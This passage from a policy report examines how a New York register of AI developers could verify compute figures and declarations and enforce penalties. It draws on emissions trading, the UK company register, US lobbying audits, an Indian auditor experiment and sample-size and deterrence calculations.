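A counter would need an equivalent of the reference gases, such as a program whose number of operations is known in advance. Multiplying two square matrices with 16,384 rows takes about 8.8 × 10^12 operations under the usual counting rule, and a chip could do it a thousand times in under half a minute. An official would compare the counter's reading with the known total, and repeat the test at light, medium and heavy loads in case the counter's accuracy depended on the load. Once or twice a year, inspectors could also repeat part of a real training run on their own chips as an independent check. If the counter consistently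 read low, the developer would scale up its figures as a power plant does. The developer must not be able to tell when a test is running, or it could make the counter accurate only during tests.

Missing records are easier to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a model on 35,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, for 1,900 hours at 40 percent utilisation. The true total is 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below New York's threshold. If the developer loses the records for 100 of those hours and the register counts them at full capacity, the count for those hours rises from 5 × 10^24 operations to 1.26 × 10^25. The total becomes 1.03 × 10^26, and the developer has to register.

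Assuming full capacity for four days of lost records seems harsh, so a register could use a graduated scale like the American one. A developer with good records would fill a short gap with the utilisation just before and after it, and a long gap with a figure near the top of its recent range. Only a developer that often lost records would have to assume full capacity. In a compute balance, the same rule would leave the developer with more computation to explain, so losing records would be a poor way to hide a run.

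The incentive would still be much weaker than in the Acid Rain Program. A power plant must surrender an allowance for each extra ton it emits, whereas a developer already well above a compute threshold pays nothing more for an extra 10^25 operations. New York could change this when it divides the cost of running its register among developers, for example by basing each share on declared compute. That would also give developers a reason to declare less, so it makes sense only if officials can check the figures.

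Field audits should be easier for AI than for power plants because there are few developers. If ten developers had ten large sites each, and each audit cost $100,000 (about ten times what EPA paid), auditing every site once a year would cost $10 million.

### What does not transfer

A power plant emits sulphur dioxide through one or a few fixed stacks, but an AI developer can spread its computation across several sites, countries and companies. It can train on its own chips in Texas, rent more in Malaysia and buy synthetic data from another company, and a counter in Texas would record only the first of these. Measurements can therefore give a complete total only when combined with a chip register and cloud records.

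Officials can also check a stack monitor's readings against the sulphur in the fuel burned. Every 1,000 tons of coal that is 2 percent sulphur contains 20 tons of sulphur, which can form about 40 tons of sulphur dioxide. If a plant without pollution controls burns that much coal and reports 15 tons, something is wrong. Electricity use is the closest equivalent for chips, but it is a much rougher guide to how much computation they performed.

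The purpose of a computation also matters to a compute registry, whereas an emissions registry counts a ton of sulphur dioxide the same way whatever the electricity was for. A chip's counter doesn't show which model, if any, an operation belongs to, so somebody has to read the job records and judge what each run was for. The European system of verifiers suits this part of the work better, provided that officials check the verifiers.

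## How registers of declarations are audited and enforced

Even with better instruments, many entries in an AI register will still be declarations. Registers of company owners, lobbyists and government AI systems also consist of declarations, and officials have now tested all three.

### The UK's register of companies and their owners

For most of its history, Companies House, which keeps the UK's company register, had to accept any filing that was complete and in the right form. A fraudster could list a stranger as a director or a stranger's home as a company's office. Since 2016 the register has also listed "people with significant control", normally anyone with more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes, and companies declared these owners in much the same way. Since March 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 has let the registrar question entries and remove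 false ones.

In the first year of its new powers, Companies House challenged 100,400 companies over false, misleading or incorrect information (Rocca, 2025, *Companies House Claims New Powers Are Yielding "Real-world Impact"*). By mid-2026 it had removed 151,000 misused office addresses, 119,000 addresses of company officers, 95,200 addresses of owners and 22,900 documents (National Law Review, *Cleaning House*). The register covers about five million companies, so roughly 3 percent had an office address removed. The true error rate is probably higher, since staff found these cases by looking for abuse and an address is one of the easiest fields to check. Nobody seems to have checked a random sample to find out how many declared owners are the real ones.

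Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to prove their identity, for example with a passport, and existing directors and owners had a year to do so. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reports that only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of owners had complied by the end of June 2026. Compliance rose quickly as the deadline approached. ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026) reports that 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements by 11 November. Companies House had verified 12.18 million appointments, or 83 percent of those on the register. (Someone who directs three companies has three appointments.) About 2.5 million appointments were still unverified, and about two million of those were overdue.

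The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data, or about six for every thousand verified appointments. However, Companies House's *Why identity verification is good for business* (2025) explains that the check is "designed solely to prove that people are who they say they are". Someone paid to pose as a company's owner can pass it with their own passport, and an owner whom the company never declared may not have to take it. The 83 percent therefore measures how many identities are genuine, not how many ownership claims are true.

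Two other gaps remain. People who file documents on a company's behalf won't have to verify their identity until November 2027 at the earliest, according to Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026). City AM's *Companies House disciplined over 100 staff for compliance breaches* (2026) reports that a software update in October 2025 let users view and change other companies' details, and that the fault came to light only the following March. Until then, an intruder could have changed a company's entry even if all its directors had passed the identity check.

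New York's register also has an ownership field, and DIGIT could make the same mistake by asking for passports, which don't show whether a private developer has listed everyone who owns 5 percent or more. Officials would need the developer's share records and its agreements with investors to check that.

Fines have contributed little to enforcement in Britain. By November 2026, courts had convicted 131 defendants of failing to file a confirmation statement, a company's yearly confirmation of its details, in cases where an unverified identity made the offence worse. The fines totalled £32,745, an average of about £250 each. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) lists fines of £80, £166 and £307, plus costs, in the first convictions for acting as an unverified director or allowing a colleague to do so. In an earlier trial of civil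 penalties, Companies House issued 192 penalty notices, and Rocca found that companies had paid 12 of them.

The stronger pressure comes from blocking things that companies need to do, which doesn't require a prosecution. A company can't file its confirmation statement until all its directors have verified their identities. Foreign companies that own property in the UK must declare their owners on a separate register, and those that don't face restrictions on selling, leasing or borrowing against the property.

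Companies House also plans to add a note to public entries where verification is overdue, but it has not yet given a start date, according to Market Business News' *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). An AI register could do the same with little effort, using a note such as "compute figure not checked" to let readers recognise a nominal entry.

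### A yearly random audit of lobbyists

People paid to lobby the US federal government must register, report their lobbying every quarter and report their political contributions twice a year. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), checks a sample of these reports every year. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) is the 19th of these audits.

The auditors drew 101 quarterly reports at random from 71,497. They interviewed each lobbyist and asked for documents that supported the report. They also drew 160 contribution reports and compared them with the Federal Election Commission's database. The contributions test is much stronger because the database contains separate reports from the politicians and committees that receive the money.

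| What the auditors tested | Estimated share of reports | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Documents supported the stated income or expenses | 94 percent | 10 points or less |
| Documents supported every lobbyist named | 80 percent | 10 points or less |
| May have failed to disclose a lobbyist's former government post | 22 percent | 9 points or less |
| Left out at least one political contribution | 7 percent | 5 points or less |

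The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep documents, so a missing one doesn't prove that a report is false. Omitted contributions are stronger evidence. GAO's auditors found omissions in 10 of the 80 reports that listed contributions (12.5 percent) and 4 of the 80 that listed none (5 percent). Reports that list none are more common, so GAO gave them more weight and estimated an overall omission rate of 7 percent. Audits of an AI register should also stratify their samples, treating reports that declare nothing as a separate group, because a company with something to hide may find it easiest to report nothing.

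Lobbyists amended nine of the 101 quarterly reports after GAO contacted them. They amended three of these before the interview, apparently because being selected prompted them to reread what they had filed. Lobbyists also amended all 14 faulty contribution reports, although one added only one of two missing contributions.

The effect doesn't seem to spread to everyone else. An audit two years earlier found that 7 percent of contribution reports were incomplete and that at least 23 percent of quarterly reports omitted a former post, according to State and Federal Communications' *GAO's Report on Lobbying Compliance for 2023* (2024). GAO warns that its samples are too small to detect modest changes, but these rates have not fallen sharply after nearly two decades of audits. A quarterly report has about a one in 700 chance of being selected for audit, and an error usually leads to a request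 to correct it.

Even lobbyists who file nothing face little risk. Congressional officials referred 12,391 missing reports from 2016 to 2025 to federal prosecutors in Washington, and lobbyists have since filed about 46 percent of them. The prosecutors had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work and reported no civil or criminal action in 2025.

The law doesn't require GAO to look for lobbyists who never registered or to check whether a report covered all of the lobbying, so the audit tests correctness far better than completeness. Auditors also make mistakes. While preparing its 2026 report, GAO discovered that it had miscalculated some of its results for 2016 to 2024, understating compliance by up to 11 percentage points. It published the corrected figures, and an audit office for AI should be ready to do the same.

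### Inventories of the US government's own AI

Since an executive order of December 2020, US agencies have had to list the ways they use AI. Their lists were poor, even though agencies have less reason than companies to hide anything, since they don't pay a fee for each entry or risk losing a market. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses and three reported none. Only five provided comprehensive information about every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, omitting, for example, whether a system was in use or still in planning, and two had listed systems they later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 to fix their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its next inventory as proof that it had done so, but GAO still found gaps.

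Later reviews found similar problems. The Internal Revenue Service's list of AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that more than a quarter of the entries didn't explain how the system would benefit the agency. The list also left out several AI tools that officials said they had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The auditors looked for missing systems by reading other documents and interviewing the officials responsible. The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses.

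The totals are hard to interpret because an increase can reflect new uses of AI or better reporting. In July 2025 GAO counted 1,110 uses at 11 agencies for 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Most agencies reported another increase for 2025. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was probably due to both factors, and also to NASA, whose list had grown enormously.

Much of this looks like confusion rather than deceit. Tax officials told GAO that the definition of AI kept changing, and GAO recommended clearer internal communication and a routine quality check on entries. Companies can be just as disorganised. A compliance officer who signs a developer's statement may never have heard of a model that a research team trained for its own use, so an auditor should compare the statement with purchase contracts and the cluster's job records.

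### How many entries an auditor has to check

If a share p of the entries in a large register is wrong, an entry picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p. The chance that n such entries are all correct is (1 − p)^n. An auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error needs that number to be no more than 0.05, which gives

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number.

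| Share of entries that are wrong | Entries to check |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 1 percent | 299 |

The size of the register hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 59 entries are enough for a register of ten thousand or ten million. By the same formula, an auditor who checks 59 entries and finds no errors can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the register's entries are wrong, but can't conclude that none are.

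The calculation holds only if the auditor recognises every wrong entry. Suppose 5 percent of a developer's entries are wrong, but the auditor notices only half of them, perhaps because the false entries come with plausible paperwork. Only 2.5 percent of draws would then expose an error, so the auditor would need to check 119 entries instead of 59, at greater expense, for the same chance of finding one.

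Sampling companies doesn't work when there are so few of them. If one of ten developers has filed a false statement, an auditor who visits five has a 50 percent chance of picking that one, and a 95 percent chance requires visiting all ten. New York should therefore audit every large developer and sample from the material behind each one's entries: individual training jobs, chip serial numbers, safety promises and dated test reports. Each developer has thousands of these items, enough for the formula to apply.

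How the auditor draws the sample can matter more than its size. Suppose a developer's cluster ran 5,000 jobs in a year, and one of them, with 8 percent of the chip-hours, was an undeclared training run labelled as customer service. If the auditor picks 59 jobs at random, the chance of including that one is 59 in 5,000, or 1.2 percent. If the auditor instead picks chip-hours at random and examines the job each one belonged to, each draw has an 8 percent chance of landing on the hidden run, so 36 draws give a 95 percent chance of finding it. Financial auditors use the same method when they sample dollars instead of invoices.

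The developer must not know in advance which jobs will be sampled. Officials could have it commit to its job list with a hash before they draw the random numbers that select the jobs. Some methods for repeating training runs already work this way.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the fee, so an auditor with a reputation for honesty could expect to lose customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other:

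- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund instead of payment from the plant;
- independent engineers went back to some plants and repeated the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59 percent did.

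Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how much plants differ from one another.) Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations. Honest reports probably would have had less effect if the regulator had been unwilling to act on them.

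This is unusually good evidence because plants were randomly assigned to the new audit system, but Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random, paying them centrally, repeating their measurements or giving them a bonus for accuracy. Measuring smoke with a standard instrument is also easier than judging whether an AI company's safety tests were adequate. If two competent auditors can reasonably disagree, a different result on a repeat visit is much weaker evidence that the first auditor was dishonest.

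AI laws have so far dealt with only parts of this problem. California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits covered by the bill. The agency would publish information about them in a public register, and anyone could report an auditor's misconduct. It is unclear whether the bill became law. The register would help developers avoid unqualified auditors and help officials notice auditors with many complaints. But the company being audited could still choose the most lenient auditor on it, so enrolment alone would not remove the main conflict of interest.

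Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo independent audits, whereas AB 1405 regulates the auditors. If Illinois lets developers hire their own auditors, as is usual in company law and the EU's carbon market, those auditors will have the same incentives that failed in Gujarat. "Independent" normally means that the auditor has no other ties to the company, and Gujarat's auditors could have met that definition while depending on the plants for their next job.

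New York does not require audits, but it already has a way to fund them. The department charges large developers for the cost of administering the RAISE Act, and if the legislature added an audit duty, those charges could cover auditors' fees. DIGIT could then keep a list of qualified firms, pick one at random for each developer, and pay a second firm to repeat perhaps a tenth of the work.

Random selection of auditors would be difficult in practice because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model or audit a large cluster, and some of them already work for the developers. If only five firms were qualified, a random draw would still take the choice away from the developer, but DIGIT would have to exclude any firm that had recently worked for that developer, and might be left with two. A developer could also reasonably refuse to show its training methods to auditors who would be inspecting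 a rival the next month. Longer appointments of two or three years, with strict confidentiality and no second term, would reduce that problem but give the auditor and the company more time to become friendly.

### When a penalty deters

A penalty deters a company that is merely weighing costs against benefits if

q × F > G

where q is the chance that officials catch and penalise the violation, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains. Raising a fine does nothing if q is close to zero, and certain detection does nothing if F is less than G.

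New York's fine of $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement comes to $365,000 a year, or 0.073 percent of the $500 million revenue threshold. If DIGIT cost $5 million a year to run and ten developers shared that equally, a company that stayed off the register would save $500,000 a year. If officials caught it after a year, it would owe its share plus the fine, $865,000 in all, so staying off the register would save money on average unless the chance of getting caught exceeded 58 percent. That chance is close to 100 percent for a famous AI company but could be far lower for the trading firm that uses its own model internally.

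The rule for false statements also doesn't specify when the daily penalty starts. The text published by the New York State Senate imposes it while a developer "fails to correct false information", which could be counted from the filing or from when somebody points out the error. If a court chose the later date, a company could leave a false owner on file for two years, correct it the day after DIGIT pointed it out, and owe almost nothing.

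The attorney general can seek larger penalties for some violations by large developers, including certain misleading statements, failures to report incidents and breaches of the developer's own safety framework. The National Law Review gives the limits as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The EU's AI Act allows providers of general-purpose models to be fined up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares these maximums for a developer just above New York's revenue threshold and one with $50 billion in revenue.

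| Penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, no statement or a false one | $365,000 a year | 0.073 percent | 0.0007 percent |
| New York, first serious violation | Up to $1 million | 0.2 percent | 0.002 percent |
| New York, each later violation | Up to $3 million | 0.6 percent | 0.006 percent |
| EU, general-purpose models | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | Slightly over 3 percent | 3 percent |

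Suppose a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could make an extra $20 million by skipping a test it promised in its framework and releasing a model a month early. A $1 million penalty, about ten minutes of revenue, wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. If the attorney general counted the skipped test, the misleading transparency report and a false quarterly summary as three violations, the maximum penalty would rise to $7 million, still well below the $20 million gain. The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which would deter the company if the chance of paying it were above 1.3 percent.

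That comparison makes the EU look somewhat better than it should, because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine on a first offender. A company's lawyers will look at the fines regulators have actually collected, and the record elsewhere isn't encouraging. The FDA could fine clinical-trial sponsors thousands of dollars a day, but for years it didn't fine any.

A false entry can have consequences beyond fines. A person who knowingly files a false document with a New York public office can commit a crime under the state's general penal law, and an executive may worry more about a criminal record than about a $1 million fine for the company. Cruise also faced a criminal case over its incomplete crash report. Customers and investors may react badly too if the finding becomes public. These consequences are hard to quantify, but for the best-known developers they probably outweigh any penalty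 in the RAISE Act.

The ban on operating without a current statement could be the strongest sanction. If a developer with $500 million in revenue makes 8 percent of its sales in New York, a halt would cost it $40 million a year in revenue, about 110 times a year's worth of daily fines. But section 1428 gives DIGIT no explicit way to enforce a halt. The attorney general could perhaps use Executive Law section 63(12), which lets her ask a court to stop a business that repeatedly breaks the law. A judge might well hesitate, though, to cut off a service with millions of users because its developer's statement was out of date.

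The British property rule is easier to use because nobody has to request it case by case. New York could get some of the same effect by requiring its own agencies, and the hospitals, insurers and banks it supervises, to check the published list before they buy an AI service. However, this requirement would not affect a developer with no customers.

### New York's evaluation centre and enforcement unit

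Governor Hochul launched Binghamton University's New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research in November 2026. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that more than 80 scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, the state's $500 million research partnership. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) adds that they will look at whether people can manipulate AI systems, get dangerous results from them or use them to compromise someone's privacy.

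The centre could check claims about AI much as the engineers in Gujarat checked measurements by repeating them. When a developer publishes a transparency report claiming that a new model refuses to help with biological weapons, the centre could test the released model itself and compare the results. Developers don't choose the centre, which makes it more independent than most auditors, but the state should make sure that none of its donations come from companies whose models it will test.

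The centre can check little else. Engadget points out that it can study only what companies disclose publicly, so it can't examine an unreleased model. That excludes the internal use covered by New York's quarterly risk summaries. Testing a finished model also wouldn't reveal how much compute went into it, who owns the developer, or whether the company ran its own tests before releasing it. Checking those entries requires the company's records.

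The attorney general's new enforcement unit is better placed than DIGIT to get documents. She can subpoena them when she investigates repeated or persistent illegality, a power that the RAISE Act doesn't expressly give DIGIT. The Act creates no private right of action, according to the National Law Review, so an injured person can't sue under it. If the unit doesn't pursue a false safety claim, the Act's larger penalties will probably never apply to that claim.

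Routine checks in New York should be manageable. The prosecutors in Washington had about 12,400 referrals to deal with, but New York may have only ten or so large developers. Checking 59 items from each would mean 590 checks a year. At four hours each, they would take 2,360 hours, slightly more than one full-time job for someone who understands both training logs and the law. The attorney general's lawyers normally start with a complaint or a suspicion, so routine checks fit better at DIGIT, which would refer cases to them when a developer refused to explain a discrepancy. DIGIT would first have to use its rulemaking power, or ask the legislature for a new one, to make developers keep their job records and open them on request.
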